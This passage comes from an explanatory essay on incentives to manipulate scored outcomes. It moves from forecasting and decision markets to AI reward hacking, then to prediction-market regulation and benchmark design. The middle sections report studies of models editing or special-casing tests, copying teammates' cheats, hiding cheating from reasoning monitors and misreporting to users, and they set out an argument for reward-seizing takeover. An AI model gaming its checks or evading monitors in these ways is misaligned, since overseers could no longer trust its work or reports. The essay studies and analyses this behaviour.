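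Chen and Kash showed that the network can fix this by giving every option some chance of being chosen. Suppose the hospital follows the forecasts 95% of the time and does the opposite 5% of the time, and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option it took. Her expected payment is then the sum of her scores for the two options, whichever one looks better. That sum is 0.84 + 0.91, or 1.75, if she is honest, and about 1.19 if she lies about extra care. Boeken and colleagues trace this weighting to Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*.

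Under this scheme, one in 20 patients gets the worse treatment, which raises the average risk of death from 20% to 23.5%. The hospital could instead give the worse treatment only once in 1,000 times, but the rare payments to the forecaster would then be up to 1,000 times a normal score, and the forecaster would have to believe that the doctors would actually do it. Hudson doubts that people can commit to very bad actions whenever a random draw calls for them. A machine-learning system would also need a lot of training data to learn from such rare events.

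Markets make the problem worse. In an example from Othman and Sandholm, a trader believes that a company's first plan has an 80% chance of success and its second has a 75% chance, while the market prices are 80% and 30%. If she corrects the second price to 75%, the company still chooses the first plan and she earns nothing. If she raises it to 81%, the company chooses the second plan. Her squared error is then 0.06², compared with the market's 0.45², so she makes about 20 cents on a one-dollar score, and the company has taken the worse plan. Traders who know better have no reason to correct her. Choosing between the plans at random doesn't always solve this. Chen and Kash describe a company that picks each of two plans with a probability proportional to its price. Even if the prices are correct at 80% and 70%, the next trader does best under their scoring rule by moving both to 75%, and the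 company can then no longer tell from the prices which plan is better.

### Advisers who care about the decision

So far the forecaster has cared only about her score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert who also has a stake in the decision. For example, a mayor plans to hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and to rent a banquet hall if it is. The town's weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner.

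Suppose the mayor moves indoors if the forecast is above 40%, the forecaster believes the chance is 30%, and he gets 100 dollars if she rents the hall. If he raises his forecast to just over 40%, he loses about 0.1², or one hundredth of a full score, so a full score would have to be worth 10,000 dollars to keep him honest. Boutilier's solution is for the mayor to compensate him with 100 dollars whenever she chooses the park. He then no longer cares where she holds the ceremony, and an ordinary scoring rule works again.

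The mayor has to know about the 100 dollars. If she underestimates his interest by 20 dollars, and a full score is worth 1,000, he still gains by exaggerating when his true belief is within about 14 percentage points of the threshold. Further away, the lie costs him more than 20 dollars. Boutilier derives similar limits on how much an expert will misreport and how much the principal can lose, and suggests penalizing errors more heavily near the thresholds where the decision changes. That seems useful for small conflicts of interest, but it offers little help with an adviser who hides a large one.

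Another approach is to give the expert a share in the result. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* studies a principal who follows a single expert's recommendation. If the expert receives 1% of whatever the project earns, he recommends the most valuable option. The principal can also offer him shares at rising prices. The expert buys until the price reaches what he thinks a share is worth, which reveals how much he expects the project to earn.

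Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a principal can't reliably get more than this from one expert. If she also pays him for predicting the exact outcome, he may recommend something bad but predictable. For example, an excellent option might have ten equally likely outcomes, while a poor one has a certain outcome. Under the version of the quadratic score they use, an accurate forecast earns 0.1 for the excellent option and 1 for the poor one. Boeken and colleagues found a partial solution for cases where the principal knows that any two options differ in value by more than some margin. She can then add an accuracy bonus too small to outweigh that margin.

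Shares work only if the principal can measure what the result is worth to her. That may be simple enough for a company. Hudson objects that in many settings people can't specify what they value, and that an outcome may change their values or their ability to report them.

### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own proposal, which needs no measure of value, has two forecasters each predict the result of every option. Each earns her own score minus the other's. When they disagree about an option, the principal believes the more optimistic forecast.

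Suppose both forecasters tell the hospital that extra care would raise the risk of death to 95%. The hospital withholds the care, both correctly predict the resulting 90% risk, and each earns zero. Either could do better by truthfully saying that care would lower the risk to 20%, because the hospital would believe her and give the care. Her rival's forecast would then be off by 75 points, and she would earn 0.75², or about 0.56, at the rival's expense, so the shared lie can't last. Steering the hospital towards a predictable death doesn't help either forecaster, because it raises both scores equally.

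Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the principal takes her preferred option and both forecasters are honest about it. They gain nothing by lying about the other options, though those forecasts may not be strictly accurate. He also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can guarantee these results only if the forecasters' scores offset each other, so a principal is unlikely to create these incentives by accident.

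The proof assumes that both forecasters know the same things, and the result can fail if they don't. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 45%, but one forecaster wrongly puts B at 20%. If her better-informed rival is honest, the principal chooses A and both forecasters earn zero. If the rival reports 51% for B, the principal chooses B. The rival's forecast is then off by 6 points and hers is off by 25, which earns the rival about 0.06. The principal's chance of success falls by 5 percentage points because the rival knew she was underestimating B.

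The options must also be specific. In Hudson's example, a diner who asks only which restaurant to choose leaves the forecaster free to influence what he orders. The diner could instead ask about every dish at every restaurant, and Hudson shows that even a very long list can be searched quickly by repeatedly comparing one half of it with the other.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated principal favoured the actions whose forecasts looked best. Networks trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about whichever action the principal took, because their forecasts led her to choose predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. When networks were trained against a copy of themselves, both their accuracy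 across all actions and the principal's results kept improving.

A second experiment began with networks that had already learned to steer. Training each network against a slightly altered copy of itself reduced the steering faster and further than removing the reward for it. Training against an exact copy worked about as well as removing the reward. Hudson suspects that small disagreements between the altered copies help, because the more accurate copy then gains when the principal picks the action they disagree about.

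These experiments show that a reward for steering can produce steering, and that competition can undo it. They provide little evidence about how common steering is, because Hudson deliberately let the training signal pass through the forecast's effect on the principal's choice. The networks were also far simpler than language models, so the results don't establish whether a language model trained to forecast real events would behave the same way.

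Training on past events gives a model no direct reward for steering, since its forecasts can't change what has already happened. Hudson lists other ways steering could arise. A model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or continue behaviour it learned from old data when people act on its answers. Competition between models could also favour steering without anyone intending it. If a company tries many models and keeps the one with the best record, it may keep one whose forecasts came true because people believed them.

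## AI systems rewarded for results

The networks in Hudson's experiments could raise their scores only through their forecasts. An AI system that writes software or controls a robot can often change its score more directly, because the scoring program runs on the same computer or reads a sensor the system can reach.

### Changing the rule, or what the rule sees

Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean earning a reward in almost any way the designer didn't intend. Reward tampering is a narrower problem, in which the system interferes with the process that produces its reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study it in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*.

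An AI system's reward function is a rule, usually a computer program, that turns information about the world into a number. A system can tamper with the rule by changing the program or the human feedback that trains it. It can also tamper with the information the rule receives, so that the rule works correctly on false information.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with a robot on a small grid that should bring diamonds, but not rocks, to a goal area. In one version, one square sets the points for a diamond and another sets the points for a rock. Stepping on either square flips its value between +1 and −1. At first the settings wrongly reward rocks, and a user elsewhere on the grid corrects them if the robot passes by. A robot that maximises its reward sets both values to +1 and collects everything. In another version, the robot can't change the values, but its reward depends on what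 its camera sees. It earns the most by covering the lens with pictures of diamonds and then going to the goal area.

If someone heated the Paris thermometer, they tampered with an input. They would have tampered with the rule if they had rewritten the contract's terms after people placed their bets.

Exploiting a badly written goal is different from tampering. Suppose a builder opens an unfinished bridge for one afternoon to collect a June bonus. The builder hasn't falsified any record or changed the contract, which didn't require the bridge to stay open. Similarly, a coding system can write a program that recognises the test questions and returns the expected answers. This exploits the test without altering it, whereas editing the test file would be tampering. Most of the cheating researchers have observed in language models exploits the test in this way or copies an answer the system wasn't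 supposed to see.

### The break-even terms in training

Suppose a coding task pays n points for passing its tests. Honest work passes with probability h and costs c points, perhaps because the trainer deducts something for long attempts. Cheating passes with probability t and costs k. If the grader detects cheating with probability d and deducts F points for it, cheating earns more when

n(t − h) > k + dF − c

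This is the same formula as the bettor's, with honest work in place of forecasting. Unlike forecasting, honest work also changes the outcome, as the principal wants it to.

In a simple example, passing a task earns one point. Cheating passes 95% of the time, and its effort subtracts 0.01 points, compared with 0.05 for honest work. Detected cheating loses one point. If honest work passes 60% of the time, the grader must detect 39% of cheating for honest work to score higher on average. If honest work passes 95% of the time, detecting 4% is enough. If honest work can never pass, the grader must detect 99%, and even with a two-point penalty it must still detect about half.

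A penalty has this effect only if it enters the training signal. Telling a system not to edit the tests doesn't change what training rewards unless the grader also deducts points for editing them. The formula describes which behaviour training reinforces. A released model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) usually earns no reward, but it may keep that behaviour.

### Would an advanced agent seize its reward?

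*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would intervene in its own reward. Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* sets out the argument's six assumptions and concludes that, if they hold, such an agent would kill everyone.

The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* gives a simple example. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and tries to make it as high as possible. Its past rewards have always matched both the number on the box and the number the camera recorded.

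The argument first assumes that the agent can come up with explanations of its surroundings at least as well as a person can, so it will think of both possibilities. Cohen defends this assumption by arguing that an agent could hardly outperform a human therapist without forming equally good ideas about why a patient is depressed.

The agent must also have no strong bias against the camera explanation. Cohen accepts that an agent that has only played chess may have such a bias, because it may find it much simpler to suppose that reward comes from winning than from a memory cell in some computer. But Cohen expects most useful agents to have a detailed model of the real world, in which cameras and memory cells are ordinary objects.

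Two further assumptions are that the agent sensibly weighs the benefits of learning against the drawbacks, and that it can test the two explanations with little loss of reward. For example, it could test them by holding a piece of paper marked "1" in front of the camera. Suppose the box shows 0.8 every day and putting up the paper takes effort equivalent to losing half a point. If reward follows the camera, the paper gains the agent 0.2 points a day, or 200 points over 1,000 days. Even if the agent gives the camera explanation only a 1% chance, the expected gain is 2 points, so the experiment is worth doing. An agent that plans just 10 days ahead would gain at most 2 points, so at the same odds its expected gain is at most 0.02 points and the experiment isn't worth doing.

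If the agent runs the test, its reward matches the paper, which rules out the box explanation. No observation could rule out the camera explanation, because the reward always matches what the camera records. From then on, the agent tries to control the camera's view.

The last two assumptions turn this into a catastrophe. One is that an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Cohen's exception is an agent sealed in a room with its operator until the task ends. The other assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat people in a contest for resources, if winning is possible. More energy can always make the camera a little safer from asteroids or human interference, so the agent would always have a reason to take more.

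Cohen puts the chance of such a catastrophe at 39% or more if human-level AI arrives by 2070. Cohen reached this figure by adding up deliberately generous guesses for each way humanity could survive, such as a 20% chance that governments ban dangerous agents and enforce the ban. The estimate is only as reliable as those guesses. The argument about the camera doesn't depend on the estimate, but it does assume that the agent plans far ahead to maximise reward, which critics dispute.

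### The reply that reward shapes habits

Some alignment researchers reply that a trained system generally won't aim at reward. In common training methods, reward adjusts the system by strengthening whatever computations led to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at those moments are about rubbish, so the training strengthens those computations. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has little reason to seize the button, because pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and the rubbish would stay on the floor.

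These critics also argue that selecting systems for high reward need not produce systems that want reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people make that their main aim. If a system is rewarded for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is the only red object in every training maze, training favours a system that heads for red objects just as much as one that wants reward.

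Cohen answers that some tasks require a system to pursue reward deliberately. For example, an agent might have to play one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 tries at each. To do well, it has to use the results of its early tries to work out what earns reward in that game, and then do that. Cohen argues that such an agent would find that this strategy also works elsewhere. Cohen also thinks the critics rely too much on the fact that people don't maximise the reward signals in their own brains. Many human desires, such as sexual attraction, are innate, so people are a poor guide to how a machine that gets its goals from reward alone would behave.

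The video game example shows that a capable agent must be able to find out where its reward comes from, but not that it would choose reward over the task when it can't have both. The critics argued that a system would settle on other goals before it had any concept of reward. Their case is weaker for language models than for the robot, because a language model has already read about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reasoning about reward from the start. Some of the critics have accepted this and now consider reward-seeking more likely than they did in 2022.

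### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that cheats on a test may be pursuing reward, or it may be repeating a habit that training strengthened. Good behaviour that the grader rewards has the same two possible explanations. To tell them apart, researchers need to change what earns reward, or what the model believes earns it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match.

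In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training documents because a model that reads these claims in its instructions may infer that it is being tested.

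Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The models were snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. An early snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing and 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 16 percentage points. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

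The snapshots also followed the grader on trivial matters, such as whether to use double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later snapshots increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, but their choices changed much less when the conflict did not involve the grader. The researchers also trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests, which raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86. They cite earlier work, including a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which training on open reward hacking made models behave worse on unrelated prompts.

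This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a model that acts on its beliefs about reward, since habit alone doesn't easily explain the results. It's weaker evidence that training can produce an agent like Cohen's, because the method can't distinguish a model that pursues reward for its own sake from one that satisfies the grader for another purpose, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The promise-breaking model also still finished its task, whereas Cohen's agent would abandon the task and take control of the reward number.

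### Tasks that no honest system can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured cheating by giving models coding tasks they could not pass honestly. They changed the tests in existing tasks to contradict the written instructions, so any model that passed had cheated. One version had a single test that required a wrong answer, and the other had two tests that required incompatible answers. They told models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw.

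On a collection of 349 repairs to real software, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test was wrong and 54% when two tests conflicted. On a second collection of 103 self-contained programming puzzles, each with one wrong test, it cheated 2.9% of the time.

Some models edited the tests, which is tampering. Others wrote code that recognised specific tests, or that counted how often it had run and changed its answer accordingly. Some made their program's output count as equal to anything the test compared it with, which is close to tampering because the comparison then succeeds whatever the output is. On the repairs with conflicting tests, Anthropic's Claude models mostly edited the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mix of methods.

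Zhong and colleagues then varied the conditions. Their changes correspond roughly to terms in the break-even formula, although nobody was paying the models.

Hiding the tests made cheating much harder and cut it almost to zero, but it also made the models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored that performance. Read-only access worked well against models that cheated mostly by editing tests, but less well against models that used other methods.

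Cheating also fell when the models could end a task by requesting human help. On the repairs with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate dropped from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller. A bettor who can't profit from forecasting or intervening can stay out of the market, and these models seem to have needed a similar option.

The effect of stricter instructions varied by task. On puzzles with conflicting tests, they cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the repairs, a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54%. An instruction carries no penalty, so its effect is more like that of conscience in Becker's model than that of a fine.

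The researchers also asked other AI models to look for cheating in the records. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the repairs. In the earlier example, with a one-point penalty, a monitor that caught 65% would deter cheating when honest work passes 60% of the time, but it would not be nearly good enough on an impossible task.

### Newer models, and whether they admit it

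Models from 2026 vary widely in how often they cheat. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts at impossible tasks, and they reported the contradictory test in 238 of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 103 of 120 attempts. It rewrote its solution to satisfy the bad test and never touched the test file. It clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 19 of those 103 cases.

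The same study had first given each model 200 written dilemmas and asked what it would do. All three models rejected the shortcut every time. Such answers are a poor way to predict cheating. Across the five models in the main comparison, they were only weakly related to how often a model later cheated, and chance could explain the relationship.

Findings also differ on whether harder tasks lead to more cheating. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) tested eight models on twenty tasks, three times each. Models tried to cheat at least once on all but two tasks, and more models tended to try on harder tasks. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of tasks that had originally been easy.

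Both results fit the break-even formula. Making a solvable task harder lowers the chance of honest success, which makes cheating more attractive. On an impossible task that chance is already zero, so the original difficulty mostly affects how hard it is to cheat. A model may still need to understand a large program before it can find a shortcut.

### How cheating spreads among agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams and can see one another's code. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether they also copy one another's cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a separate run of a model, which was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna in about four-fifths of cases. Every agent got a programming problem with one faulty test and a rule against tailoring code to the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or give up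 and report the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record, 94% of agents cheated after seeing that the automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated.

A record like this can encourage cheating by supplying a method, which makes cheating easier, and by suggesting that cheating goes unpunished. Vaid found some support for both effects. Showing lone agents a working cheat, without saying where it came from, raised the number who cheated from 4 in 60 to 12 in 60. Agents who saw no cheat, but read that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

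Punishing the original cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat also cheated. The agents themselves were not penalised, and they could still see from the rejected code how to pass the test.

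Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was still unlabelled in the record, compared with 82% if it was already marked as accepted. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

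The habit didn't last well. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, agents solved two problems in one conversation. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted on the first, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect seems to have come from what the agent could see in the conversation at the time.

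Claude Opus 5.5 again never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But this result may not carry over to other settings. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

### What greater capability does

A more capable system finds honest work easier, but it also finds cheating easier. The break-even formula doesn't determine which effect is larger.

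Suppose a weak system passes a task 20% of the time by honest work and 10% by cheating, because it rarely finds a way to cheat. It does better by working honestly. A stronger system passes 40% of the time honestly and 90% by cheating. If both methods take equal effort, a pass earns one point, and detected cheating loses one point, the grader must detect half of all cheating to remove its advantage. A still stronger system passes 98% of the time honestly and 99% by cheating, so detecting 1% is enough. In this example, the incentive to cheat rises with capability and then falls. On an impossible task it would only rise, because honest work can never succeed.

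The figures in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) also rise and then fall. The researchers, at the data company Scale AI, examined 3,810 successful attempts at five sets of tasks. They counted a violation only when the record showed that there was a way to cheat, that the model knowingly used it, and that this was linked to the score. The table shows the results for SWEBench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, with each company's models listed from older to newer.

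| Model | Passed tasks examined | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

In much of this cheating, the system found the official solution in the project's stored history. This is more like trading on secret information than heating a thermometer, because the system gets the answer early without changing the test.

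Greater skill at honest work explains part of the later fall in cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on 71 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra passed 8 fewer tasks overall, so Astra must have solved at least 63 of those 71 honestly. Of the 36 tasks on which Fable 5 had cheated, Fable 5.1 passed at least 20 honestly and failed 12. A system optimizing only for its score would have kept cheating on those 12, so something else probably changed too, perhaps its training or its access to the stored solutions. Luo and colleagues didn't give every model the same access, and they treat the comparison as descriptive.

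Reward hacking depends at least as much on opportunity as on the model. Fable 5 had violations on 73% of its passed SWEBench Pro tasks but 1.5% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Luo and colleagues also cite a finding by Von Arx and colleagues that o3 hacked its reward in 30.4% of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see the scoring program in the first set. Because rates vary this much between tasks, it would be rash to accept the conclusion in *Coding or Cheating?* that recent Claude models have stopped reward hacking. That study used Opus 4.8 as its example, but an audit by the coding company Cursor found that the same model had often looked up existing fixes.

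Capability can also lower the chance of detection. Vaid describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) in which a monitor caught a model cheating by reading its written reasoning. When the researchers penalized models during training for cheating that the monitor flagged, models under strong training pressure learned to keep cheating without revealing it in their reasoning.

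## Changing the payment rule

Heavier penalties can teach a model to hide its cheating, and they do nothing to people who never get caught. A principal can instead change what she pays for. Intervention earns more than forecasting when n(p′ − p) exceeds k + dF − c. A payment rule can therefore discourage intervention by shrinking the stake n, by tying payment to an outcome the agent can't affect, or by making the record that decides the payment harder to alter.

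### Refusing to pay on some outcomes

An exchange that doesn't offer a contract sets n to zero. American exchanges already have to reject some contracts, because *Core Principle 3* (in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations) allows them to list "only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation". Each exchange has to apply that test to its own contracts. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that about 220 contracts were listed in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone, or over 250 a day.

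In March 2026, staff at the CFTC, the derivatives regulator, told exchanges which sports contracts to worry about. Morgan Lewis' *CFTC and Division of Market Oversight Issue Two Releases on Prediction Markets* (2026) quotes their examples, which include injuries, fights, and anything that depends on one person or a small group, such as a referee's decisions.

The regulator then approved a formal rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The CFTC's June proposal, *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), gives the reasoning, though details may have changed before approval. It covers contracts that involve crime, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming (which includes sport), and lists factors for and against allowing them.

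A contract on one pitch by a named pitcher would probably fail, because a single player or coach can decide it. Contracts on a particular player's injury, officiating decisions, fights between players and school sports would probably fail too. Contracts on final scores, season records and a player's statistics over a whole game would probably pass. The CFTC reasons that many people contribute to a final score, and that no single act settles a player's total.

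It applies similar reasoning to crime. Someone who bets that a certain shop will be robbed can profit by robbing it. A contract on a city's robbery rate over a long period may still be useful to insurers, and the rate is hard for anyone to change. Raising the yearly count from 9,950 to 10,000, for example, would take fifty more robberies.

The line in sport is less convincing, because the evidence suggests that manipulation there is hard to detect. The CFTC believes that a tennis player's or golfer's attempt to skew a game "would typically be detectable" from the play and the player's record. But Clase's own catcher noticed nothing odd about the pitches, and the sumo study needed thousands of bouts to find its pattern. Tennis is also easy to fix, because one player controls the result. A single player can hold down his own statistics as well. The basketball player Jontay Porter pleaded guilty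 in 2024 to a scheme in which he left games early so that bets on low totals for him would win.

The rule also depends more on the subject of the bet than on who can change the outcome. Temperature isn't on the list of activities, so a contract settled by one unguarded thermometer only has to pass the older test. The ban on pitch contracts changes little in practice. Front Office Sports (2026) reported that the exchanges did not offer next-pitch bets when the proposal came out, and the gamblers in the Clase case used state-licensed bookmakers.

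Banning a contract may also send bettors abroad. The CFTC counts that risk as a reason to allow the contract, particularly when demand is strong. But strong demand makes it easy to build a large position, so this reason is strongest when bettors would profit most from changing the outcome.

Macey and Enriques want exchanges and the CFTC to keep a contract off the market if a market participant can materially influence its outcome, either directly or through people she has influence over. They call such contracts corruption-prone. Their model is the insurable-interest rule, which bars people from insuring a life they have no stake in, rather than relying on prosecution after a murder. The comparison is a good one because keeping a contract off the market works without detecting manipulation. Punishment deters only if the chance of detection, d, is high enough, and nobody knows d for a new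 kind of contract.

Taken literally, their definition covers far too much. It includes one of their own examples of an ordinary contract, on whether the Federal Reserve will cut interest rates in September, because twelve officials decide that by vote. Macey and Enriques concentrate on "granular outcomes" and on contracts that create severe incentives for harm, but these are still matters of degree. An exchange could make the judgement less arbitrary by comparing the largest position a trader could build with the smallest stake at which anyone would break even by changing the outcome. A Federal Reserve official has one vote in twelve, casts it on the record, and would lose her career and perhaps go to prison if caught selling it. Selling it would be worthwhile only if a trader could build an enormous position, while a person with a hairdryer needs only a few hundred contracts.

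### Limiting the stake

A principal who wants to keep a bet can cap it at a small amount, such as baseball's 200-dollar limit on pitch bets.

Suppose a winning 200-dollar bet that a pitch will be a ball earns a profit of 200 dollars, the lower reading of what the gamblers reportedly won on 15 June 2025. They would need 25 winning bets to cover one alleged 5,000-dollar bribe, and 50 to cover the 10,000 dollars that prosecutors say they paid for the pitch that day. If the batter ruins one rigged pitch in twenty by swinging, the average profit falls to 180 dollars a bet, and the gamblers would need 28 and 56 bets instead.

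A gambler can still place fifty bets through ten friends who each hold accounts at five bookmakers, but then ten people know about the fix. If each has a 5% chance of talking, the risk that at least one does is 40%. With fifty friends who each have one account at the same bookmaker, it is 92%. Most of the cap's protection therefore comes from the chance of detection.

A cap per account gives little protection on a platform that doesn't verify its users' identities, because one person can open fifty accounts. The French regulator complained that Polymarket didn't verify identities. A cap also works only if there is a bribe to recover from the winnings, and there is none when a player throws a bad pitch as a favour to a friend.

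The league also excluded pitch bets from parlays, which combine several bets into one that pays only if all of them win. Without that rule, a gambler could put 200 dollars on a parlay that included a rigged pitch, at odds long enough to win thousands.

Caps reduce the reward for research as well as for intervention. In the earlier example with 2-cent contracts, the study covers its cost once the forecaster can buy 667 contracts, while intervention earns more than forecasting only above 3,973. With a cap of 2,000 contracts, the forecaster makes 40 dollars, while the intervener would lose 1,440 dollars.

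This gap exists only because the intervener expects to pay a penalty. Without it, she would break even at 641 contracts, fewer than the forecaster needs, so any cap high enough to make research profitable would also make intervention profitable. Even with the penalty, she could use a second account to hold 4,000 contracts, slightly more than she needs to break even.

A trader may also have money at stake outside the exchange. Insurance contracts as well as bets depended on the Charles de Gaulle thermometer's readings, and no exchange can cap what its customers stand to gain from an insurer.

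### Making the record harder to move

When Polymarket replaced its Paris sensor with another single sensor, it left the cost of moving the record, k, much as it was.

Averaging several thermometers would help less than taking their median, or middle reading. Suppose three thermometers had all peaked at 18.8°C on 15 April and a bettor had heated one of them to 21.9°C. The average would have been 19.8°C, and the bet against 18°C would still have won. The median would have stayed at 18.8°C unless the bettor had heated a second thermometer too.

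In the 2-cent example, having to tamper with two sensors instead of one raises the break-even stake from 3,973 contracts to about 7,800, if tampering with each extra sensor costs as much as the first and adds a separate 5% risk of the penalty. With five sensors, the intervener has to tamper with three, which raises the break-even stake to about 11,500. Extra sensors also make tampering visible before the exchange pays. Comparison with nearby stations exposed the April spike, but Polymarket's contract didn't use their readings.

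It must be hard for one person to influence several of the instruments that determine a payment. LIBOR, an interest-rate benchmark, was an average of estimates from a panel of banks, and its administrators discarded the highest and lowest quarter of the estimates before averaging. Traders rigged it anyway, partly by getting colleagues at several banks to submit numbers that suited the traders. A discarded estimate can still change the average by pushing another estimate into or out of the middle half.

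A benchmark can use real trades instead of estimates, but the designer must then decide how much weight to give each trade. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) models an administrator who wants an accurate estimate of an asset's value, when some of the people whose trades supply the data profit if the benchmark moves. Duffie and Dworczak found that a trade's weight should generally grow with its size, then level off for large trades.

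Small trades are dangerous because a trader can lose a little on one and gain more from its effect on a benchmark. Suppose a benchmark is the unweighted average of 100 trade prices, and a trader holds 1,000 contracts that each gain a dollar when the benchmark rises by a dollar. She buys one unit of the asset from a cooperative seller for 5 dollars too much. She loses 5 dollars on the purchase, but it raises the benchmark by 5 cents, which earns her 50 dollars on her contracts.

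If the benchmark instead weights each trade by its size, and 10,000 units are traded in all, her one-unit purchase moves it by a twentieth of a cent. That gains her 50 cents, but the purchase still costs her 5 dollars. A larger purchase doesn't help, since the cost and the gain rise in proportion. The manipulation is profitable only if she holds more contracts than there are units in the benchmark.

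If trades are weighted by size alone, one trade of 5,000 units would make up half of the benchmark, and an odd price on that trade would make the benchmark wrong even if nobody had manipulated it. Levelling off the weights of large trades makes the benchmark less dependent on any one of them. It gives up little protection against manipulation, because distorting a large trade is already expensive.

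No weighting helps much when the contracts are much larger than the market they refer to. Contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars relied on LIBOR, but banks made few of the loans whose rates it was supposed to measure. Regulators eventually replaced LIBOR with rates based on much larger markets.

Spreading a measurement over time works on the same principle as spreading it over trades or instruments. Polymarket spread its measurement over time when it replaced a single bitcoin price with a 60-second average. But any kind of spreading can make the record less useful to somebody. A vineyard owner who insures against frost wants the temperature in her vineyard, and a median of five stations across the region may miss the frost that kills her vines. These methods also protect only the record of an event, so if a tennis player loses a set on purpose, ten cameras will all record the same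 score.

### Keeping out people who can act

An exchange can bar people from trading on outcomes they can change. Baseball forbids its players to bet on the sport, and firms can bar a project's engineers from trading in a market on the project's release date.

Barring people who can change the outcome can make the price less accurate, because they often know the most. Suppose outsiders give a release an even chance of shipping on time. Three engineers can delay it, and nine other employees, such as testers and accountants, can see how it is going but can't affect the date. If all twelve trade, the price settles at 90% or 10%. If only the nine trade, it settles at 80% or 20%. If no employees trade, it stays at 50%. The expected squared error is 0.09 with all twelve, 0.16 without the engineers and 0.25 without any employees. Barring only the engineers, rather than all twelve, keeps more than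 half of the improvement from employee trading.

So the ban should depend on whether traders can change the outcome, rather than on what they know about it. The CFTC instead favours exchanges that bar traders likely to have inside information, check customers' identities and share information about suspicious trades with sports leagues. It also recognises that the price contains little information if the only people who know anything about an event may not trade, as with the location of a military attack or a referee's calls in a particular game. It considers this a reason to refuse the contract altogether.

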